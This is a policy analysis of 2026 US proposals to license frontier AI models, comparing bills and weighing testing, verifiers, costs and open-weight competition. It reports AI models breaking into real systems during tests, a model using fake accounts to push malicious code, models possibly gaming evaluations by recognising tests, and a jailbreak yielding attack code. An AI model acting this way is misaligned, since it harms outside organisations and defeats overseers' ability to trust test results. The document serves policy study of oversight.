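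Unlike any of the older approval regimes, the draft would let CAISI make developers set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep to them. The FDA, for example, can refuse a drug, but it doesn't tell companies how quickly their drugs may improve. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The draft also makes developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders. This seems to cover break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, which a check before release would have come too late to prevent.

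Of the four proposals, only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence for a model before releasing it. Private organisations would evaluate the model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as putting the Trump administration's current practice into law.

The table compares the bills. A dash marks a point that Hashim and colleagues' comparison does not cover.

| | Risk Evaluation Act | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act |
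|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations (July text) | Frontier models | Advanced models |
| Who tests | Department of Energy | Licensed private verifiers | Government staff inside the company | Private verifiers |
| Standard | None that a model must pass | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk (July); no binding federal safety standards (revised) | Set by the government | — |
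| Deadline for a decision | No decision to wait for | No approval to wait for | — | — |
| If the regulator is silent | Release can go ahead if the developer has taken part | Release can go ahead | — | — |
| Power to block | Only for developers that do not take part | Yes, for dangerous models | Yes, with separate emergency orders | Yes, by refusing approval |
| Appeal | No special procedure | — | Sponsors promise "due process" | — |
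| Internal deployment | The ban covers only release | Large developers report its catastrophic risks (July) | Tests come first | — |
| Open weights | Publishing them counts as release | Publishing them can require a new risk assessment (July) | — | — |
| State law | No override | Partial override (July); stronger state laws stand (revised) | Stronger state laws stand | Stronger state laws stand |

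The treatment of state law changed most during 2026. The parent draft of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state rules on AI development generally, but the July version overrode them only for three specific functions, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Supporters of the July bill still wanted uniform rules "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", in the words of Representative Scott Peters (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). A separate Senate draft would combine a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Developers could more easily accept a federal licence that replaced state rules, but under the three newest House and Senate proposals in the table, they would have to satisfy both.

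None of these bills was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The Risk Evaluation Act went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's record from the following June shows no later action. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven other AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

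Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, so in the meantime the government could halt models without most of the standards and tests meant to guide those decisions. It was in nearly the same position when it shut down Fable.

### One model under the MONITOR Act

Heron is a hypothetical AI model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Under the MONITOR Act, its developer would need a private evaluation and federal approval before releasing it.

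1. The developer applies in January and gives a verifier access to Heron. Its own engineers have been using the model since November, since approval before release does not by itself restrict internal deployment.
2. The verifier spends six weeks on evaluations. Heron's safeguards block nearly all harmful requests, but one jailbreak makes it produce working attack code.
3. The regulator reads the verifier's report and has to decide how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. It declines to approve Heron for now and tells the developer what to fix.
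4. The developer trains a new classifier. The verifier repeats the attack and also checks how many harmless programming requests the classifier blocks.
5. The regulator approves Heron in April, and the developer releases it. State law still applies, so California can require the developer to publish its safety protocols.

Heron reached the public about three months after the application. The developer also received a reason for the first refusal and a chance to correct the fault.

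The outcome would depend on a few lines of legal text. If the regulator had to decide within 30 days of the application, it would have to rule before the six-week evaluation was over. Starting the deadline when the verifier reports would avoid this, but then a slow verifier could hold up the model indefinitely. Updates are also a problem, because if the developer retrains Heron every month and each version needs approval, the regulator will always be reviewing a model that is about to be replaced. The regulator could exempt routine changes from new approval if they followed a plan agreed in advance, as the FDA does for medical software.

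If the developer wants to publish Heron's weights, the April decision matters far more, because nobody can recall the copies. The regulator might reasonably approve Heron as an online service but refuse permission to publish the weights, so the developer would need to state in its application which kind of release it plans.

### Private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act both rely on what the FRONTIER Act calls independent verification organisations. The idea comes from "regulatory markets", in which the government sets objectives and licensed private regulators compete to meet them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed such markets for AI in 2023, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*.

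*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues against Congress simply paying CAISI to run the tests, because the tests don't exist yet. It says several competing organisations might invent good ones sooner than a government office would, and could probably pay more for the few people able to do the work.

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, however, the government would find it hard to do without expertise of its own. Before licensing a verifier, an under secretary of commerce must find that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach an acceptable level of risk. Judging that requires knowing a good deal about how to test a model. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the bill gives the under secretary a long list of duties but creates the post in a single line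 of its definitions.

Competition could also reward lenient verifiers, since developers may avoid those with a reputation for being strict. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that developers will avoid verifiers with a reputation for being slow or incompetent, and that a verifier that does shoddy work will lose its licence. The bill tries to prevent leniency with rules on conflicts of interest and a requirement that verifiers show their independence from the AI industry. Boeing's employees, by contrast, assessed their own company's aircraft for the FAA.

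The threat of losing a licence would work best if verifiers' mistakes were discovered often. Catastrophes are rare, so a lax verifier could have a clean record for years. When something goes wrong, the July text lets a verifier keep its licence if it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer then failed to carry out. This encourages verifiers to report problems, but it also encourages them to report every conceivable one, which would make their reports less useful to officials looking for the serious ones.

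Verifiers under the parent draft would have monitored the largest developers and reported to CAISI at least twice a year, but would not have issued licences for models. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a federal or state attorney general could have asked a court to block it. The developer would have had a hearing before a judge, and the government could have stopped the release only by winning the case. Under the MONITOR Act, by contrast, the model would stay off the market until the regulator approved its release.

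### An industry-run regulator

Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, doubts that anyone writing rules can anticipate what a model will do. His office's *AI Doesn't Need a Regulator, It Needs a Referee* argues that developers cannot predict or explain every output, that criminals will find ways around safeguards, and that laws requiring companies to publish their safety tests are only a first step.

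The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a long-established private organisation through which the American brokerage industry regulates itself. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join, and their fees help to fund it. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves most of its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. An equivalent for AI could hire engineers at industry salaries and change its technical rules faster than Congress could. It could also expel developers, and if the law made membership compulsory, expulsion would amount to losing a licence.

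A single member could dominate an AI body modelled on FINRA more easily than it could dominate FINRA itself, which has more than 3,000 member firms. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models in the United States. Each would provide a large part of the budget and much of the expertise, and each would have an interest in rules that newcomers would find hard to meet. FINRA also mainly checks firms and the people who work for them, and does not approve every investment they sell. An AI body that copied it closely would therefore resemble the licence Altman proposed in 2023 more than a review of each model.

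### Vetting by CAISI

Third Way, a centre-left think tank, proposes that CAISI vet frontier models. CAISI already tests some of them by agreement, so the government would not have to build a new agency. OpenAI has published a blueprint that would make CAISI's evaluation compulsory before release. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), CAISI could not block a model under this blueprint, and the developer could release it if the evaluation was not finished by a deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would have real force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

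Suppose developers submit three models a month and CAISI can test two. If developers can release a model when CAISI misses its deadline, a third of all models reach the public without a finished evaluation. If every model must instead wait for its evaluation, 12 are waiting after a year, and a developer that submits a model then waits six months for CAISI to begin testing it. American drug law used the first rule until 1962 and has used the second since.

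Under the blueprint's rule, a developer also gains from a slow evaluation, so it has little reason to supply documents promptly or to support a larger budget for CAISI. A law could reduce this problem by starting the evaluation period only when the developer has handed over everything the evaluators need, much as Kelsey restarted the review period for the thalidomide application.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill, which leaked in October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges it much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. If he is right, the draft conflicts with Anthropic's June call for a legal power to block unsafe releases.

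## Whether tests can support an approval decision on an AI model

A power to block dangerous models is only useful if tests can identify them. Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions that make this possible for drugs, which can be summarized as five.

| Condition | How drug regulation meets it |
|---|---|
| An identifiable product | A drug is a particular molecule, which the company registers before human trials |
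| Identifiable firms | Trials are expensive and patents have named owners, so the FDA knows who is developing what |
| Tests that measure the risk | Researchers know which organs drugs tend to damage and can count cases in large samples |
| Visible testing and development | Hospitals, funders and outside statisticians take part in trials, so a company can hardly run one in secret |
| Enforceable limits | Insurers and doctors mostly avoid unapproved drugs, and the FDA can punish a known company |

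Carpenter and Ezell concluded in 2024 that frontier AI probably did not meet these conditions yet. They saw two main obstacles. Strict test requirements and limits on release would be hard to enforce, and nobody had established indicators of catastrophic risk, which they thought was perhaps the more important problem. They did not regard this as proof that approval cannot work, because test methods and industries change. Since then, some of the conditions have become easier to meet and others harder.

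### The product and the firms

Every tablet of a drug contains the same molecule, so the FDA can combine results from thousands of patients. An AI model is much less stable, because fine-tuning and added tools can change its capabilities. Safeguards matter as much, since they were the main difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A regulator would therefore have to approve the weights, tools and safeguards together.

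That package can also change by accident. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that the company hadn't noticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report. If a regulator had approved the product based on its intended safeguards, the version on sale would have been less safe than the one approved.

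Change control plans like those for medical software could cover a developer's own planned updates but not what customers add, and nobody can make the people who download an open-weight model follow one.

The firms are easier to identify, because few companies can afford to train a frontier model. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that developers use internally. Four frontier developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) took part. But many more companies build products on frontier models, sometimes with safeguards of their own. Carpenter and Ezell point out that such companies often lack the expertise and access to test a model properly.

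### Harms that nobody can count

Drug reviewers know most of what can go wrong. Doctors have measured liver damage for decades, for example, and a large trial shows roughly how often a drug causes it. Evaluators of AI models have no complete list of the harms that could come from catastrophic misuse or loss of control, and no figures for how often those harms occur.

Carpenter and Ezell distinguish between events that people can list but cannot assign probabilities to and events that people cannot even list. The economist Frank Knight wrote about the first kind in 1921, and AI may present the second. Red-teaming helps only with dangers that the testers have thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that officials ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

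Tests can miss rare events even when testers know what to look for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The company found three incidents in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems, or about one for every 47,000 transcripts. At that rate, 1,000 test runs would have about a 2% chance of including one.

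After finding a fourth incident, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. Four incidents in that total is a rate of about one in 120 million. This rate does not predict how a released model will behave, because all four incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner. In those tests, a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet, although its instructions described a simulation without internet access.

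Counting what a model can do is easier, but the tests become too easy as developers improve their models. A test for liver damage, by contrast, still works on the next drug. Before Mythos 5 came out, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not use the tasks to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

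### A trial with 153 novices

The closest thing to a clinical trial of an AI danger is an experiment on whether models help beginners do laboratory biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

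Participants worked without guidance in a real laboratory in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The five tasks followed the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence and used a type of virus common in gene therapy. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, though the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.059). A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

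The trial is weak evidence that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues expected 19% of the internet group to finish the core tasks. So few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard approximation, a trial would need nearly 900 people to have a 90% chance of detecting that effect.

That is an ordinary size for a phase 3 drug trial, and a large developer could afford it. Speed is the bigger difficulty. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, and they warn against treating them as a worst-case estimate for frontier models. By October 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had told a critic that "concerning results in bio uplift trials" were a reason for the company's strong biological safeguards (reply reproduced in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

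The researchers also made the work easier than it would be for an attacker by supplying the laboratory and materials and simplifying some of the steps. Completing the tasks is only a proxy for making a weapon, just as tumour shrinkage is a proxy for longer survival in accelerated drug approval.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which tested people on a computer, access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. This is a large effect, unlike the small and uncertain one in the laboratory trial, so a regulator's conclusion would depend on which results it relied on. The laboratory is closer to the real danger, so its results should probably count for more, but a test on a computer can be ready before a model's release.

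### Behaviour in a test and behaviour in use

An AI model may behave better in a test than it would in use if it reacts to signs that it is being tested. Its output depends on everything in its input, which can include such signs, for example an invented company or an oddly convenient opportunity to misbehave. Drug trials differ in this respect, because a drug has the same effect on the body whether or not anyone is running a trial.

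Training can produce the same gap. If a developer trains a model on situations that resemble the tests, a good score may show only that the training covered those situations. Alignment tests check whether a model acts as its developer intends. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether developers have simply taught their models to game these tests.

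A pass could be much weaker evidence of safety if models can recognise when they are being tested. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model would do serious harm in use, and the tests catch 90% of such models. A pass then lowers the chance to about 0.5%. But if a harmful model recognises the tests four times in five, and behaves well whenever it does, the tests catch only 18% of harmful models, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 4%.

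Nobody knows how large the effect is in practice. Its size was the main point on which METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. A similar dispute followed an incident in testing by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models' awareness of the test. The newer models are probably safer in use as well if training is the reason, but better results caused by test awareness would be no evidence of that.

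### What outsiders can see

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) as "low", up from "very low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples the company left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

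Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to work from. The company could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, though it removed nothing. Outside access has since improved. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, and that Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish.

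The public has gained less access to evidence than evaluators have. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive private data on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. They could publish their overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative because it might help other developers move faster.

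In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A regulator whose decision depended on such a threshold would have to determine for itself whether a model had crossed it.

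A government agency could demand the data by law, but would need people to examine it. Carpenter and Ezell note that American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners. The EU's AI Office has about 140 staff, and not all of them work on safety.

A regulator can observe a model's development more easily than its testing. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre and a lot of electricity, so a regulator could learn of a secret training run from the companies that supply computing power. This works less well for fine-tuning, which takes far less computing power, and for data centres in countries that do not cooperate. Better methods also let developers reach the same capabilities with smaller runs. A regulator cannot tell from records of computing power which tests a developer ran or what the model did during them.

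Drug regulators also get help from insurers and doctors, but Carpenter and Ezell say that comparable institutions for AI are still at an early stage.

### Harm before release

Several of the clearest cases of harm in 2026 happened while developers were still testing their models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. The fourth incident that Anthropic found took place in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic discovered it only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR.

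Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards it adds to released models, because testing without them is standard practice when measuring how well a model can hack. A review before release would have come later and might have examined only the version with safeguards. Requiring more tests could even add to the danger, since each test gives a model another opportunity to attack a real system if the test environment is faulty.

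American drug law had a similar gap until 1962, when Congress put human trials under FDA control after the thalidomide scandal. The closest equivalent for AI would be rules on containment that apply before a developer trains or tests a model with dangerous abilities. Inspectors could enforce these rules more easily than a standard for the model's behaviour, because they can check whether a test computer is connected to the internet.

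### Whether approval would create the evidence

Supporters of approval reply that companies will not develop good tests until their sales depend on the results. AI Now Institute extends Amy Kapczynski's argument about drugs to AI, suggesting that AI systems may remain poorly understood, as medicines once were, because companies can sell them without such tests. It adds that fines are a weaker incentive than control over market entry, because large technology companies budget for fines.

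The history of drug regulation supports this argument only in part. The 1962 law made good trials a condition of sale, but researchers had already developed the randomised trial. Nobody has a comparable method for measuring the risk of losing control of an AI model. Cotra therefore thinks that producing evidence should come before checking companies' safety claims, which are mostly too vague to confirm or refute. AI Now itself finds that the FDA's approach fits finished applications best. For general models, it says, identifying possible harms in advance may be impossible, and financial regulators' approach to systemic risk may be a better guide.

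What the regulator publishes would also affect how much anyone learns. Cotra wants evaluators to release as much of their evidence as possible, so that developers can copy methods that work, outside scientists can contribute and the public can tell which evaluators are competent. A dossier that only officials read would do little to achieve these aims. Developers would probably resist publication for the same reason Anthropic gave for its redactions.

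Carpenter and Ezell expect regulators to learn first from lighter rules, such as requirements to register models and report incidents. Drug regulation developed this way over most of a century. But they also warn that the most severe AI risks may cause damage that is hard to recover from, so waiting to learn from accidents could be a serious mistake.

A more modest approach is to require tests only for the few dangers that evaluators can measure. Hacking is the best candidate, because an attack on a test system either works or does not. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly*, OpenAI announced on August 7 that it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal evaluations found significant progress in coding and cybersecurity. A regulator could require the same test of every developer and set the level of capability at which work must stop. This would leave other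 dangers unexamined, but the 1938 drug law was useful even though it did not require tests of effectiveness.

### Safety cases

A developer could submit a safety case for dangers that no single test can measure. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written them. The developer divides its conclusion into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, and the reviewer looks for the weakest claim.

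Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt at something similar in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They concluded that the risk from the company's deployed models was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and one by METR. The misalignment section of the August 2026 report makes eight main claims, including that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from less pervasive forms.

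This format suits general models better than a fixed exam does, since a developer can combine many kinds of evidence and revise the argument as its models change. But the claims may depend on each other. If there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned and monitoring would miss an attack one time in five, the combined risk is 1% only if the two failures are independent. A model that can fool an alignment test may also be good at fooling a monitor. Another weakness, according to METR's October review, is that the best reason for thinking Anthropic's models safe was their limited ability, and that reason will disappear as the models improve.

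A regulator would also need a rule for cases where the conclusion seems right but the argument is poor. METR (2026) faced such a case in its review of Anthropic's February report, which rated the risk from models that automate research as very low. The company relied partly on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR found the evidence inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had no other evidence.

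METR agreed in the end because of other evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Some of this evidence existed only because the model was already in use. A regulator that put the burden of proof on the developer, as drug law does, would have had to refuse a model that both Anthropic and METR considered safe in this respect.

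## What a licence would cost and who would hold the power

A regulator that puts the burden of proof on developers will sometimes hold back a safe model. AI models go out of date much faster than drugs or crops, so each month of delay takes up a larger share of their useful life.

### How much of a model's life a review takes

Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering a rule that advanced models be "proven safe" before release, "just like an FDA drug". *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, published in Out of Control, a newsletter that opposes licensing, objects that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while models often stay on the market for only 10 to 15 months. This compares a drug's whole development with a model's time on the market. The FDA's review takes little more than a year, so it makes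 more sense to compare the review time with the product's useful life.

Suppose an AI model leads its rivals for either a year or three months, a drug sells for 12 years before cheap copies arrive, and farmers plant a crop trait for 20 years. The table shows how much of each period a review would take up.

| Length of review | Model that leads for a year | Model that leads for three months | Drug (12 years) | Crop trait (20 years) |
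|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 8% | 33% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Six months | 50% | All of it | 4% | 2.5% |
| Two years | All of it | All of it | 17% | 10% |

The recent pace is closer to one new version every three months. According to the dates in Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and the stronger Fable 5.1 at the start of September, and Fable 5.2 was in the lead by early December. A six-month review would have kept Fable 5 off the market until December, when two better versions existed.

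These percentages apply to a developer that has to wait while its rivals do not. If every developer waits equally long, each model still leads for as long as before, but its lead starts later, and users always have a model older than the best one in existence. If the value of the best model doubles every year, a permanent lag of 30 days makes the model available to users about 6% less valuable than the best one. The gap is 29% for a six-month lag and 75% for a two-year lag.

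People waiting for a new model can still use the previous one, whereas a patient waiting for the first drug for a disease may have no treatment. A short delay to a slightly better model therefore does little harm. A delay does more harm when the new model can do something no earlier model could, but such models are also the ones that most need review.

### What users lose and defenders gain

Out of Control lists medical benefits that a review would postpone, such as software that reads scans and the discovery of new drugs. A 30-day review would matter little for scan-reading software, which has to wait months for FDA clearance anyway. Drug researchers who use a general model directly don't have to wait for that clearance, so the review would delay them by the full 30 days.

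In computer security, delaying a model's release keeps it from attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected partners in April 2026, and by the autumn anyone could download GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model with roughly comparable hacking ability. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open from the start. After he made that claim, so many critical software flaws came to light in one month that people called it "Black October", and security teams struggled to keep up. Lambert largely stands by his view, though he says he is nervous about it. He notes that the trouble has mostly affected companies running large digital products.

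The outcome was milder than the disaster some people predicted in April. Partners may have used the months of restricted access to repair the most important software, or the danger may have been smaller than it looked. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without knowing what would have happened if access had not been restricted.

A head start also helps only people who can install repairs in time. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. A hospital that updates its equipment once a year would gain almost nothing from a 30-day wait, even if the manufacturer wrote the repair on the first day. But if the wait keeps the model from defenders too, nobody can use it to find the flaws. Early access for defenders therefore provides more safety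 per month of delay than a review that withholds the model from everyone.

### When slower adoption is best

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) examines when society should adopt a powerful technology slowly. It models an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one. The new technology improves faster but may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If a disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology is, and some sectors cannot switch back to the old one. Nobody knows in advance whether a disaster is coming, but it looks less likely with each year that passes without one.

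Under their assumptions, a sector should switch to the new technology when

αN − O > μλη × [O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)N / (ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the immediate gain. N and O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss. It is the product of the current estimate of the chance that the technology is dangerous (μ), the rate at which a disaster would then arrive (λ), the chance that the sector would be stuck with the technology (η) and the value of what the sector would lose from then on. That value includes the old technology's output and the damage (δ) in excess of the new one's output. The discount rate is ρ, and the two technologies grow at rates g_O and g_N.

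If damages are large, faster growth can be a reason to adopt more slowly. As g_N approaches ρ, the last term becomes very large, because damage grows along with capability. A short delay gives up little compared with a long and rich future.

In one numerical example, the chance that the new technology is dangerous starts at 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors could not switch back to the old technology, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

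These figures are a poor guide to AI models, partly because the example assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. The formula implies that even the safest sector should wait about 18 years in the slower-growing case. If the new technology instead started out 50% better, about 12% of sectors should adopt it immediately.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, however little it uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that society discovers harms only by using the technology, and often reaches the opposite conclusion.

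Gans's model has two periods. Suppose AI yields benefits of 10 in each period but does damage of 30 if it is harmful, and that benefits in the second period count for 90% as much. If nobody could learn whether AI was harmful, adoption would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below 33%. If full adoption in the first period reveals any harm, and society can then stop, the threshold rises to 49%. At a 45% chance of harm, society expects to lose 3.5 in the first period but gain 4.95 in the second, when it continues only if the technology has proved safe. If adoption is irreversible, the threshold for adopting fully at once falls to 21%.

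The choice between the two approaches therefore depends on whether laboratory tests can reveal a harm and whether anyone can undo it. Gans's reasoning fits a chatbot that gives bad financial advice, since users will report the problem and the developer can correct it. It does not fit a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because the first sign of harm might be the pandemic itself. It is also a weak argument for publishing weights. Gans is mainly concerned with less extreme harms, such as misinformation and lost jobs.

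Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a regulator faces a firm that may know more than she does and doesn't bear all the harm it causes. The policy with the best guaranteed result is an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. She would also have no reason to abandon it later. A staged release to successively larger groups of users comes closer to such a limit than a single yes-or-no decision before sale. But to set the cap, the regulator still has to put values on the benefits and harm and estimate how likely they are, and there are no agreed figures for frontier models.

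Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxing the technology at different rates in different sectors, or temporarily banning it in the most dangerous ones. A licence for a general-purpose model is less precise, because it delays safe uses as much as dangerous ones.

### Large firms and small ones

Fixed approval costs are one likely reason large companies dominate engineered crops. Out of Control predicts the same for AI but gives no figures. A $20 million dossier, for example, would take 0.4% of the annual budget of a developer that spends $5 billion a year, but 20% of everything a start-up with $100 million has raised. The wait can cost more than the paperwork, since a start-up that spends $10 million a month would spend $60 million during a six-month review.

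However, hardly any start-ups train frontier models. The Center for American Progress names only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as having a clear lead. If a licence applied only above a high threshold, as the duties in the FRONTIER Act do, it would cover a handful of companies that can easily afford it. It would be a greater burden for a company about to catch up with them. If every fine-tuned version of an approved model needed its own approval, the licence would also affect thousands of businesses. The effect on competition therefore depends mostly on where the law sets the threshold and how it treats modified models.

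Leading developers could also benefit from the wait for approval, because they can keep using a new model to build the next one while their customers and smaller competitors are limited to older models. Helen Toner, the interim head of Georgetown's CSET, says in a comment reproduced by Encode, an AI policy group, that many of the most worrying risks come from developers' internal use of their models. She argues that barriers to release would not reduce those risks and would keep outside experts from getting access for longer. Her objection is much weaker if the licence also covers internal deployment and gives independent testers early access.

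### Models the licence does not cover

An American licence cannot stop people from downloading a Chinese model. If a foreign open-weight model soon matches the models that the licence covers, the licence protects the public from misuse only until then.

Raschka measures this gap by looking up when a proprietary model on public sale first reached the score of today's best open-weight model. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model overall, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the general lag at about four months.

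The gap in hacking ability seems to be wider. The research group Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores behind this estimate come from only a few tests. Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

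The licence protects the public until the review ends or an open-weight model catches up, whichever comes first. For the catch-up time, the table uses Raschka's figure of three months for general ability and Epoch AI's estimate for hacking.

| Time off the market | Protection, general ability | Protection, hacking | Further wait without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 month | 1 month | None |
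| Six months | 3 months | 6 months | 3 months (general), none (hacking) |
| Two years | 3 months | 6–7 months | 21 months (general), 17–18 months (hacking) |

The actual protection could last longer. Some developers train their models on the answers of released ones, so delaying an American release may also delay the models trained on it. Similar benchmark scores also don't show that two models are equally useful to an attacker.

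Supporters of a licence can reply that six months is worth having if defenders use it well. A licence also does more to prevent accidents caused by the licensed model than to prevent misuse, since those accidents are just as harmful when a foreign competitor exists. But refusing a licence for years makes little sense as protection against misuse unless other countries apply similar rules. Extending the licence to American open-weight models would not change this much as long as the best Chinese open-weight model is ahead of them.

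### Favours, grudges and free speech

An official who can block a model can do so for reasons unrelated to safety. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuses it to the Democrats. He might also delay one company's model while approving that of a rival his family has invested in. Under secret rules, the public might never learn of such a decision.

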